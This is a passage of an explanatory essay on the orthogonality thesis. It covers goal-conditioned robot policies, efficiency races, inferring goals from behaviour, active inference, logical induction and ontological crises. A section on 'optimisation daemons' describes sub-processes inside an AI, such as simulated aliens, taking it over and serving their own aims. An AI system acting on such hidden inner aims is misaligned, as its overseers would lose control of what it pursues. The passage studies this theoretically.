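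This doesn't yet give the robot the *best* policy for each goal, because it can't list the visits for every possible policy. A forward-backward model therefore trains a whole family of policies, each with a label z, which is a list of d numbers. It works as follows:

1. A "forward" network F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. A "backward" network B(s′) summarises how the agent gets to state s′. Each summary is a list of d numbers.
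2. The networks learn to make the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) match how often the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Later visits count for less.
3. Policy z learns to choose the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. The training needs no reward function, because it can use labels chosen at random.
4. When someone supplies a reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s) × B(s) over a sample of states. It then follows policy z.

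The planning for all these goals happens during training, so loading a new goal only requires computing an average. This makes the method less precise, because two reward functions that give the same z produce the same behaviour, however much they differ otherwise. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that the method can find the best policy for any reward if d grows without limit and the training data cover every state. With a finite d and poor coverage, it tends to collapse to a few policies.

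They tested an improved version on a simulated humanoid body. They also trained the model to move like people, using about 29 hours of recorded human motion, to keep the policies useful. They then gave it 45 reward functions for various movements and compared it with a standard algorithm that learned each task separately and with a planner that had a perfect model of the simulation.

| Method | Average score | What it does with a new reward |
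|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 249.7 | Learns a new policy from scratch |
| Planning afresh | 178.5 | Takes at least 30 minutes to plan and act for one episode |
| Forward-backward model | 151.7 | Computes z and completes the episode in about 12 seconds |

An episode lasted 300 steps, or ten seconds of simulated time. The forward-backward model scored 61% as much as separately trained agents, and a version with about eleven times as many parameters scored 72%, so part of the gap came from the size of the network. The scores may also exaggerate the gap. Fifty human judges thought the model and the separately trained agents succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often, and found the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases.

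"Any reward" has a narrow meaning here too. The model senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a building or handle objects. It also does badly at movements far from the recorded ones, such as those on the ground. Training it to imitate people made it more useful by favouring some goals over others.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. In simulation, they compared the version meant for the robot with an idealised one that had complete information and unvarying physics. The robot's version did 26% worse on reward tasks, 11% worse at reaching poses and 2% worse at following motions. Both versions had to be ready for many goals, so these losses come from the realistic conditions.

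A single model could make the physical robot walk, sit, crouch and raise its arms in response to simple reward functions. When the researchers added two rewards together, the robot walked backwards with its arms raised. They demonstrated only a few selected tasks and gave no success rates. With a 4 kg weight attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. The researchers then searched for a better z, without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

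Loading a goal can also go wrong. The agent estimates z from a random sample of states, so the same reward function can produce different policies on different attempts. For one reward in simulation, a few of these policies did very badly.

### An agent that never switches

The strong thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal, so someone who wants a paperclip maximiser can give it stored answers about paperclips and leave out everything that matters only for staples. The burden of being ready for staples is therefore no objection to the thesis. In Yudkowsky's story of the aliens, the people who work for pay carry this burden, because they have to be able to work for whoever offers the most. If anything, Millidge's argument implies that the purpose-built maximiser has an advantage over them.

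The results for known rewards also give the thesis a little support. The formula SAH²/ε² applies to every reward function, so no goal in these worlds needs much more exploration than that. But this is the worst case, and some goals may need far less. The formula is also for the number of episodes rather than the amount of computation, and it requires a list of states that the reward function can score, which the designers of a diamond maximiser don't have.

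An agent with one final goal still needs some flexibility. A paperclip maximiser might need steel this month and a new furnace next month, and may not have foreseen either. Arbital similarly argues that fetching milk from the refrigerator because you want to drink it isn't much harder than fetching it for its own sake. An ambitious agent may therefore need much of the readiness that Millidge describes to pursue its instrumental goals. This would be demanding, but an agent pursuing human welfare would face the same difficulty, since it would need steel and furnaces too.

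### Is 95% efficiency enough?

A better objection would be that some final goals reduce an agent's efficiency more than others. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how much such a difference would matter. Christiano wanted the gap to vanish, while Yudkowsky would accept 95% of a rival's efficiency. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI with human values would really be worse off at that level, for example in a race to settle other galaxies. Christiano replied that a gap of this size would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". But even if the standard were 50%, he would say only that the thesis was "very likely" to be true.

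Christiano's doubt about large computations unrelated to an agent's goal applies to the middle levels of the agent's behaviour. In a paperclip factory, these are tasks like scheduling deliveries and testing alloys. To test alloys sensibly, you may need to know whether the product has to be strong or just cheap.

He imagines a system that uses only 0.0000001% of its storage, or one bit in a billion, to hold its goal. If a goal takes 1,000 bits to state and each component keeps to this proportion, any component smaller than a trillion bits has to work without the whole goal. A ten-bit goal would fit into components a hundred times smaller. An agent could save space by pointing to a description stored elsewhere, but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

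Whether this counts against the strong thesis depends on what the agent is compared with. The extra work for complicated goals could make the thesis fail Christiano's strict standard. But people paid to pursue the same goal would also have to keep it in mind when they tested alloys, so an agent that wants it for its own sake is at no disadvantage compared with them.

Christiano used a toy race to estimate the harm from a 5% gap. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. More exactly, its natural logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693. Christiano says that a project with a 5% handicap has "maybe a 48% chance" of being more productive. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if the two projects vary independently:

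1. The handicap multiplies one project's productivity by 0.95. Since ln 0.95 = −0.051, this lowers the average of its logarithm by 0.051.
2. Subtract the other project's logarithm from this one's. The difference follows a bell curve with an average of −0.051 and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 = 0.980.
3. The handicapped project wins if the difference is above zero, which is 0.051 / 0.980 = 0.052 standard deviations above the average.
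4. About 47.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the project has roughly a 48% chance of winning.

The result depends on how much luck there is. If productivity typically varied by a factor of only 1.1, the same handicap would leave a 35% chance. Christiano adds that the handicap matters more with more competitors, or when the race is long enough for luck to average out. Taking his other views into account, he estimates the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hopes that even slight cooperation between projects could avoid it.

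Larger efficiency gaps are much worse. By the same calculation, a project half as efficient as its rival has a 24% chance, and one a tenth as efficient has about a 1% chance. Christiano worries that people can easily persuade themselves that an approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, which would leave it practically no chance. So he would rather hold researchers to the strict standard, unless it turns out to be unattainable.

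## Can behaviour show which part of an agent is its goal?

The designer of an intelligence engine knows which part of it is the utility function. Anyone else has to work this out, and may have only the agent's behaviour to go on. This is hard because the same behaviour can fit many different goals.

### Trading beliefs for values

Suppose Ada and Ben each manage a paperclip workshop, and steel will be either cheap or expensive next month. A factory would make 4,000 paperclips if steel is cheap and none if it is expensive, while recycling scrap would make 1,000 or 2,000, respectively. Ada thinks both prices are equally likely and values every paperclip equally. Ben thinks steel is twice as likely to be cheap, but he cares only half as much about paperclips made from cheap steel.

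| | Steel is cheap | Steel is dear | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Factory | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Scrap | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ben's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Factory | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Scrap | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Both of them build the factory. In general, you can multiply the probability of each possible world w by any positive number c(w), as long as you divide every score in that world by the same number:

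P′(w) = P(w) × c(w) / C

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / c(w)

U(a, w) is the score of action a in world w, and C is the sum of P(w) × c(w) over all worlds, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Every expected score is divided by C, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In the example, c is 2 for cheap steel and 1 for expensive steel, so C is 1.5.

New evidence doesn't help to tell Ada and Ben apart. Suppose both read a forecast that is three times as likely to appear if steel will be expensive than if it will be cheap. Ada's probability of cheap steel falls to 1/4, and she now expects 1 from the factory and 1.75 from scrap. Ben's falls to 2/5, and he now expects 0.8 from the factory and 1.4 from scrap. Both switch to scrap.

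*The Obliqueness Thesis* describes this trade between beliefs and values, as does an earlier post by Abram Demski, *probability is real and value is complex*. Demski credits the idea to several people, including Vladimir Nesov, who noticed it in 2009, and the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who had made a similar observation long before.

The trade works only if scores can depend on the world as well as the outcome. Ben, for example, values four paperclips made from cheap steel as much as two made from expensive steel. If you knew in advance that he valued all paperclips equally, you could work out his probabilities from his choices.

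Economists have studied this problem for decades. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks it has an even chance of success. If she died, he would enjoy money half as much, so he would rather win $60 if she lives than $100 if she dies. The statistician Leonard Savage's method for inferring beliefs from bets assumes that money is worth the same to someone whatever happens, so it wrongly implies that Mr Smith thinks the operation has a 2/3 chance of success. If he would be too devastated by her death to care about money at all, the method implies that he thinks she has no chance of dying.

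Sometimes a person's bets show that something is wrong. Suppose that losing his wife would make Mr Smith cautious, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him. He would rather win $100 if the operation succeeds than if it fails, since 100 is more than √100 = 10. But he would rather win 25 cents if it fails, since √0.25 = 0.5 is more than 0.25. The large bet suggests that he thinks success is more likely, while the small one suggests the opposite. But when the bets are consistent, they can't rule out a trade like Ben's. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution needs information about preferences that goes beyond choices.

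### Rotating the whole picture

Demski's post extends the trade to the agent's own actions. Each event has a probability P and an expected score V, and Q is P × V. If you plot P and Q as the coordinates of a point, you can rotate all the points by the same angle θ without changing any choice, provided that the probabilities stay positive:

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

In the post's example, a traveller can go left or right and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. If the traveller thinks it is equally likely to take either path, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left is worth about 0.97 and going right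 about 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the rotation also makes a traveller who goes left 75% likely to be in Right World, as if choosing a path were evidence about where the paths lead.

Commenters found this correlation strange, and Demski agreed. Savage's axioms rule it out, but Jeffrey and Bolker's allow it. One commenter preferred to justify probabilities first, by requiring beliefs to be consistent with each other, and to introduce utilities later. That seems a reasonable way to separate probabilities from utilities, but it relies on more than the agent's choices.

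Taylor uses the simpler trade to argue against the strong thesis. Beliefs depend on intelligence, since smarter agents tend to have more accurate ones. If values and beliefs can be exchanged for one another, values seem unlikely to be independent of intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some others in the essay, because a defender could reply that only some beliefs change with further thought, and that values belong with the ones that don't.

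A simpler reply is that trading beliefs against values in an agent's description doesn't change its choices. An agent that makes a million paperclips still makes a million after you redescribe it, so the redescription can't reveal a hidden handicap, which is what would refute Yudkowsky's version of the thesis.

### Preferences written as probabilities

Some theories of the mind go further and express goals in the same terms as beliefs. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, describes an agent that acts to bring about the observations it "expects" in a special sense. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give the rule for turning a utility function U into a distribution of preferred outcomes:

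P(o) = e^U(o) / Σ e^U(o′)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o′. If making a clip scores 2, making a staple 1 and making nothing 0, the preferred probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Taking logarithms gives back the original scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their order or the differences between them. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) likewise shows that the logarithm of a desired distribution can serve as a reward function, though it questions whether writing preferences this way is a good idea.

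Rewriting the scores as probabilities is harmless, but agents may use them differently. Sajid and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while one that matches a distribution tries to spend time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability. In a workshop that could make anything on demand, the maximiser would make only clips, while the matcher would make clips 67% of the time, staples 24% of the time, and nothing for the rest.

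*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, says that whether this removes the distinction between a belief and a goal depends on the version of the wider theory. In an "optimistic" version, there are no separate desires. A thirsty person goes to the tap because they stubbornly predict that they will drink, and drinking makes the prediction come true. The prediction has to survive contrary evidence, or a few hours without water would persuade the person that they don't drink when thirsty. But it also has to change if they learn that the water is contaminated. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that it is hard for a prediction to do both. He builds on David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences", which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

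In the newer version, the agent has one distribution for what it thinks will happen under each policy and another for what it prefers, and it chooses a policy partly by how closely the two match. Because the agent can believe it is in one state while wanting to be in another, Junker and colleagues count its preferences as desires in the ordinary sense. The agent has a goal that a designer could replace, even though the goal is written as a probability distribution.

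The goal can still affect what the agent comes to believe. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four agents navigating a small grid. Their preferences were strong or weak, with or without intermediate goals along the route. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the grid worked, because they explored less. So two agents of the same design can form different world models because their goals differ, and an observer who knew only what they had learned might attribute the difference to ability.

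*Active Inference* (2026) notes that if an agent in one of these models does something odd, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model, because its decision mechanism always minimises the same quantity. This makes the agent easier to interpret, but only because the theory specifies in advance how the agent plans, whereas nobody knows how people plan.

### Planners and rewards

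Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when the planner is unknown too. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Such a system has to explain a person's policy π as

π = p(R)

where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

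Take the robot in the corridor of five rooms, which always goes right, towards the clips in room 5. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the policy with the highest score | R: 1 for reaching the clips, 0 otherwise | Goes right |
| Perverse: chooses the policy with the lowest score | −R: −1 for reaching the clips, 0 otherwise | Goes right |
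| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward | Any | Goes right |

The perverse planner works because choosing the worst policy for −R is the same as choosing the best policy for R. The indifferent planner outputs the same policy whatever the reward function, so for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. A wrong guess could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to an assistant that has no information about which reward function is right. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible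 for any policy under any reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the intended one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here simplicity favours explanations that look contrived, such as a planner that ignores every reward. They measure simplicity as AIXI does, by the length of the shortest program.

Consider a woman who leaves home at ten past eight every morning and misses her train. The natural explanation is that she wants to catch the train but underestimates how long it takes to get ready. The argument against finding this explanation by simplicity goes as follows:

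1. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can also generate it, because a short instruction applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than her policy itself.
2. If you have a program for her policy, you need only a few more lines to build an indifferent planner that always outputs it, paired with a reward of zero.
3. A few lines also give a reward function of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. Paired with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, this makes her perfectly rational. Reversing the signs of both gives another pair that fits.
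4. These contrived pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
5. The natural explanation contains more information than her policy, because it also has to state which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. So it is probably longer than the contrived pairs.
6. Even if it isn't, you can reverse both of *its* signs at the cost of a few more lines. You then have a woman who wants to miss her train and plans in just the wrong way to do so, which leads her to miss it.

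Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, each contrived pair needs 1,000 more bits, and the natural pair needs 50,000 more because it includes a full account of her mistakes. AIXI's weights halve with each extra bit, so each contrived pair gets 2^49,000 times the weight of the natural one.

Step 5 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and mistakes would need to include details like these. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. None of this rules out a short account that nobody has found, but even if there is one, step 6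 would still be a problem.

The other steps depend on the programming language, since you could invent one in which the natural explanation is a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring simple operations, such as reversing a sign or choosing the largest number, to have short programs. This condition is sensible, and ordinary languages meet it.

### What else could an observer use?

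People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to e^V, where V is the action's value. If catching the train is worth 2 more to the woman than missing it, she should leave on time e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as she leaves late, or on about 88% of days. This rules out the perverse planner, because a noisily rational person usually does what is better for them. But if she misses the train twenty days running, the assumption implies that she wants to miss it, because it allows for random mistakes but not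 systematic ones like hers. Researchers have tried to include particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but each method works only if the person has those biases.

You could also watch the agent in many different environments. If the agent is perfectly rational, this can in principle reveal its reward function, up to changes of scale that don't affect its choices. If you move the clips to room 1 and the robot goes left, you know its policy isn't just "go right". But it might still have a perverse planner and a dislike of clips, or an indifferent planner whose fixed policy is to go wherever the clips are. You can learn more about the policy from new environments, but the theorem holds even when you know the whole policy.

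Evidence from inside the agent could help more than behaviour alone. If someone found a stored score for clips, they could change it and see whether the robot started fetching staples.

### Attributing a goal by how well it explains behaviour

Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts what an agent does, without trying to identify the agent's true planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes such a measure. For a given utility function, it takes every achievable average score, from the worst to the best, and finds the most random policy that achieves each one. An agent's goal-directedness is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts its actions than random guessing does.

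Suppose a mouse can go left or right and can see cheese on one side. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, because knowing the utility function doesn't help you predict its choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, knowing the utility function improves prediction by about 0.28 bits per choice compared with guessing. If it always goes to the cheese, the improvement is one bit.

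A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores one bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that some people would prefer to give such a mouse a negative score. That would be easy, but it would be a convention for describing the mouse. The perverse planner poses the same problem, because the measure can't distinguish a mouse that likes cheese and plans well from one that dislikes cheese and plans terribly.

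Taylor has suggested starting from intelligence and working backwards to goals. You first measure how good agents are at things that help with almost any goal, such as obtaining energy. Then you compare agents that do equally well and look for remaining differences. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser might collect energy from stars in much the same way for billions of years, and differ only in what they eventually make with it. What each one makes is a natural candidate for its goal.

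This method doesn't require an agent to contain a utility function. A mouse's brain, for example, may store something more like a value function. But some changes to a value function make an agent less capable. Suppose an agent at a fork can go to a place on the left that it values at 3 or one on the right that it values at 5, and will stay wherever it goes. The fork must then be worth 5, the better of the two. If you change the left place's value to 8, you must also change the fork's value to 8. If you change only the fork's value, to 9, the values are inconsistent, and the agent may waste effort getting to a fork that leads to nothing worth 9. So only the values of the two final places are free to vary, and they behave like a utility function. In a more complicated world, with loops and long chains of situations, finding which values are free would be much harder.

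These methods can justify treating an agent as if it had a particular goal, which may be enough to predict its behaviour. They don't establish that the goal exists as a separate part of the agent.

### A known goal that behaviour can't reveal

Suppose engineers build the corridor robot as an intelligence engine, with its utility function in a file that they can swap for another. If they install the clips file and publish only the robot's complete policy, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem fully applies. Observers can't rule out a perverse planner or an indifferent one, even though the robot's goal is in the file. So an agent can have a goal that its behaviour doesn't identify.

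There is a similar case in physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. Someone could instead build the real laws and initial conditions into a single "law" that produces the same history from any starting state. This explanation would be almost as short as the usual one and would fit every observation equally well. Yet few people would conclude from this that there is no difference between the laws of physics and the universe's initial state.

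The theorem doesn't support the strong thesis any better. A robot that has only a stored policy could go right exactly as the engine does. It would perfectly fit the description "wants clips and plans well", but it would have no goal file to replace.

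## Does a goal stay the same as the agent learns?

Taylor argues that an agent's values tend to change as it gets smarter, even if nobody tampers with them. For example, an engineer might store an agent's utility function in a file that nobody edits, but over time the agent may learn that the concepts in the file don't describe the world very well.

Taylor calls a feature of an agent "orthogonal" if it is basically independent of intelligence, and "diagonal" if it converges to a single point as intelligence increases. If final goals were diagonal, all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up wanting the same thing. Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that greater intelligence changes values without making them all converge, and that agents don't tend to divide neatly into an orthogonal part for values and a diagonal part for beliefs. It rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the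 view that final goals are diagonal. Besides the trade between beliefs and values, Taylor gives several informal arguments for the obliqueness thesis, some much stronger than others.

### Coherent preferences take computing power

An agent can maximise an expected score only if it has consistent probabilities and a score for every outcome. In a complex world no agent can compute all of these, so a weak agent has to use shortcuts, and shortcuts can contradict each other.

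Suppose a workshop manager rates three machines from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria. The manager prefers one machine to another if it scores higher on more of the criteria.

| Machine | Speed | Cheapness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Option B is cheaper and more reliable than A, C is faster and more reliable than B, and A is faster and cheaper than C. Preferring whichever option wins on two of the three criteria is a quick rule to apply, but it makes the manager's preferences circular, which could cost it all its money. A smarter manager would notice this and drop the rule. Taylor infers that weak agents tend to have incoherent preferences and very capable ones tend to have nearly coherent ones. If so, neither kind of preference combines easily with every level of intelligence. Taylor concludes that the strong thesis is false and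 the weak one doubtful.

The thesis already excludes circular preferences, and Bostrom allowed for simple systems that can't hold complicated goals. Also, if the manager wants machines only to make paperclips, its preferences among them are instrumental. Once it is smarter, it can rank the machines by how many paperclips each would make, and it will want paperclips as much as before. Taylor's argument works only if the weak manager has no final goal beyond its inconsistent rules. That may be true of many simple agents, but the thesis requires only one possible design that has a definite goal from the start and pursues it badly at first.

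### A market in unproved statements

A more interesting argument concerns agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Ordinary probability theory has no place for them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner should be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market:

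1. Each statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the probability of the statement.
2. A theorem prover gradually publishes proofs.
3. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, look for mistakes in the prices and bet on them.
4. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

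Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were stuck at 50 cents and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 20, the trader would have spent $10 by then and would gain 50 cents a day afterward. To prevent this, the market has to raise the price.

If a system of axioms for arithmetic proves only truths, its Gödel statement is undecidable, so the system can neither prove nor refute it. Shares in undecidable statements never pay out, but their prices still matter. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, the market is partly a bet on what the prover will prove, but it also values a trader's shares in every possible world that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. This makes the prices of a statement and its opposite add up to $1 in the long run, even if no proof of either exists.

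Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges, that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and that the limiting price of an undecidable statement is never 0 or 1. Many different sets of prices meet these conditions, so two such markets can converge to different prices for the same statement. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, because even unlimited thinking need not produce agreement.

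An agent's values can change as it reasons, even if they are stored in undecidable statements, which no proof will ever overturn. Taylor imagines adding new symbols for utility to the market's language. Suppose that "plastic clips count in full" and "plastic clips count for nothing" both trade at 70 cents. Once the prover shows that they can't both be true, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 and will owe at most $1. The total of the two prices must then fall to $1 or less, but the prices could end up at 60 and 30 cents, or at 10 and 80. The agent has to revise its opinion of what is valuable, but the proof doesn't determine what the new opinion will be. The designer can't fix the undecidable opinions in advance either, because it is hard to tell which statements are undecidable. Taylor therefore finds no part of the market that behaves like a fixed set of values.

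However, a designer can fix the meaning of "utility", for example by making "plastic clips count in full" an axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's market prices on an extra axiom still gives a logical inductor, so this wouldn't damage the agent's reasoning. The agent would keep revising its estimates of how many clips each plan would yield, but that is ordinary learning rather than a change of goal. Taylor's argument therefore requires part of what an agent values to stay undefined. This is plausible for human values and for any goal whose meaning depends on undiscovered physics, but much less plausible for a goal about a simulated world whose code lists everything in it.

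A commenter on Taylor's essay replied differently, saying that a goal is intractable to the extent that the best action depends on an undecidable statement, and that Yudkowsky's version already allows for this. That seems fair, although it means the thesis covers fewer goals. This market is also weak evidence about agents in general, since Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions.

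### Sub-processes with other aims

Taylor also argues from a history of failed designs. Researchers have repeatedly proposed AI systems with separate parts for beliefs and values, then realised that a powerful enough search inside the system could produce something with aims of its own, which they call an optimisation daemon.

An earlier post by Taylor, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, describes an agent that wants to design a rocket to go to Neptune. The agent could work out the design itself, or it could simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for one. The aliens might have good reason to supply a rocket that gets to Neptune, but they could also program the robots on board to serve their own values instead of the agent's. This could happen without any change to the agent's utility function.

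An agent can try to guard against this. In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor compares the problem to cancer in whales. To live as whales do, a cancer that took over a whale would have to gather food and resist further cancers, so it would need the same defences as the whale. Likewise, a daemon that takes over an agent has to protect itself from daemons of its own. If every agent needs the same defences, they don't count against the strong thesis, for the same reason that the Löbian obstacle doesn't.

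But the defences might take more work for some agents than for others. Sub-processes can have sub-processes, and each level may need its own guards. If each level adds 10% of the agent's basic workload, ten levels double the work, and a larger agent may have more levels. The agent that Christiano imagined, which wants only to survive and expand its influence, might avoid this extra work, because on average it could gain as much by taking over others as it lost to its own daemons. A reply under the post, apparently by Christiano, describes this as the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail.

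This threatens the strong thesis more directly than the market does, because having any fixed goal would handicap an agent. If the handicap grew with the agent's size, it would eventually exceed any agreed margin, including Yudkowsky's 5%. But nobody has shown that a well-designed agent would have daemons. Another commenter doubts it, because the human visual system doesn't seem to attempt takeovers. Even the respondent who takes the threat most seriously thinks the handicap probably isn't large enough to be an unrecoverable problem today.

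### Noticing symmetries

People who think hard about their values often discover that they have been treating similar things differently. Taylor lists several surprising conclusions people have reached this way, about risk, personal identity and the ethics of large numbers. Taylor doesn't defend these conclusions, but observes that they are more popular among people who have thought about them more.

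One of them is that people are far too cautious about bets. Suppose that a woman refuses a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100, however rich she is, and that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last. Since she refuses, the next $110 must be worth less to her than the $100 she might lose. The value of a dollar to her therefore falls by at least one eleventh every time she gets $210 richer. After 100 such steps she is $21,000 richer, and a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Hardly anyone values money like that, so someone who follows the argument may start accepting small bets.

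Money is mostly an instrumental goal, so this could just be better planning. Other cases look more like changes in final goals. For example, a man may want to survive and think this means keeping the same atoms. If he learns that physics doesn't distinguish one carbon atom from another, he may come to care about something else. Taylor finds it hard to see how changes like this could come from adding new beliefs to constant values.

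An agent might not have a taste for symmetry, though. A maximiser that counts every paperclip made on a Tuesday as two can understand that Tuesdays are like other days and that its rule is arbitrary. But by its own count it would do worse if it treated all days alike, so it has no reason to change. Taylor's observation is decent evidence about people, and perhaps about AI systems that learn their values from people. To make it an objection to the strong thesis, someone would have to show that an agent that kept its lopsided goal would think less well about other things.

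### Goals stated in old concepts

Taylor's argument from changes in ontology doesn't depend on taste. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world and state its goal. As agents get smarter, they tend to replace their concepts with more accurate ones, and the old goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might define its goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined.

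De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Its goal could now be to stand at the right-hand end or to stand three steps from the left-hand end, which were the same place in the four-place corridor.

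| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the goal is the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal is three steps from the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two translations rank places 4 and 5 in opposite orders, and the old utility function is consistent with both. De Blanc thinks the right-hand end is the natural choice and the other translation is somewhat forced. But if the designer had wanted the agent to stay within reach of a door on the left, the second translation would be better.

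De Blanc proposes a general procedure for translating goals:

1. Describe each ontology as a finite set of states. For each state, list how likely the agent is to see various things there, and where each action is likely to lead.
2. Look for a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back. A map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to either of two old ones with a probability of 1/2 each.
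3. Test the maps by using each model to simulate the other. Translate a new state into old terms, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. It should be close to what the new model predicts. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the agent would see.
4. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total error.
5. Give each new state the average score of the old states it corresponds to.

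If φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, the last step is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

A computer search for the best maps in the corridor example matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched new place 2 with old place 2 and new place 4 with old place 3, and split the middle place about equally between old places 2 and 3. The right-hand end therefore scores 1 and every other place scores 0. Matching places by counting from the left does badly in the test because it pairs new place 4, where the agent sees that it is at neither end, with old place 4, where it saw that it was at the right-hand end.

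The same map translates other goals less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2, the map would give new place 2 a score of 1 and the middle place, which the agent hadn't known existed, a score of about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and points out that it works only for a certain class of ontologies and requires too much computation for large ones. Taylor has a deeper worry. Big changes in physics haven't just added detail to the old theory, as would be ideal, so any translation has to warp the old concepts somewhat. You can choose the translation that warps them least, but only after deciding how to measure warping, and Taylor thinks this decision is more like a preference than something rationality can settle. That seems right, since in the corridor, for example, it isn't obvious how much a mistake about what the agent sees should count compared with a mistake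 about where a step leads.

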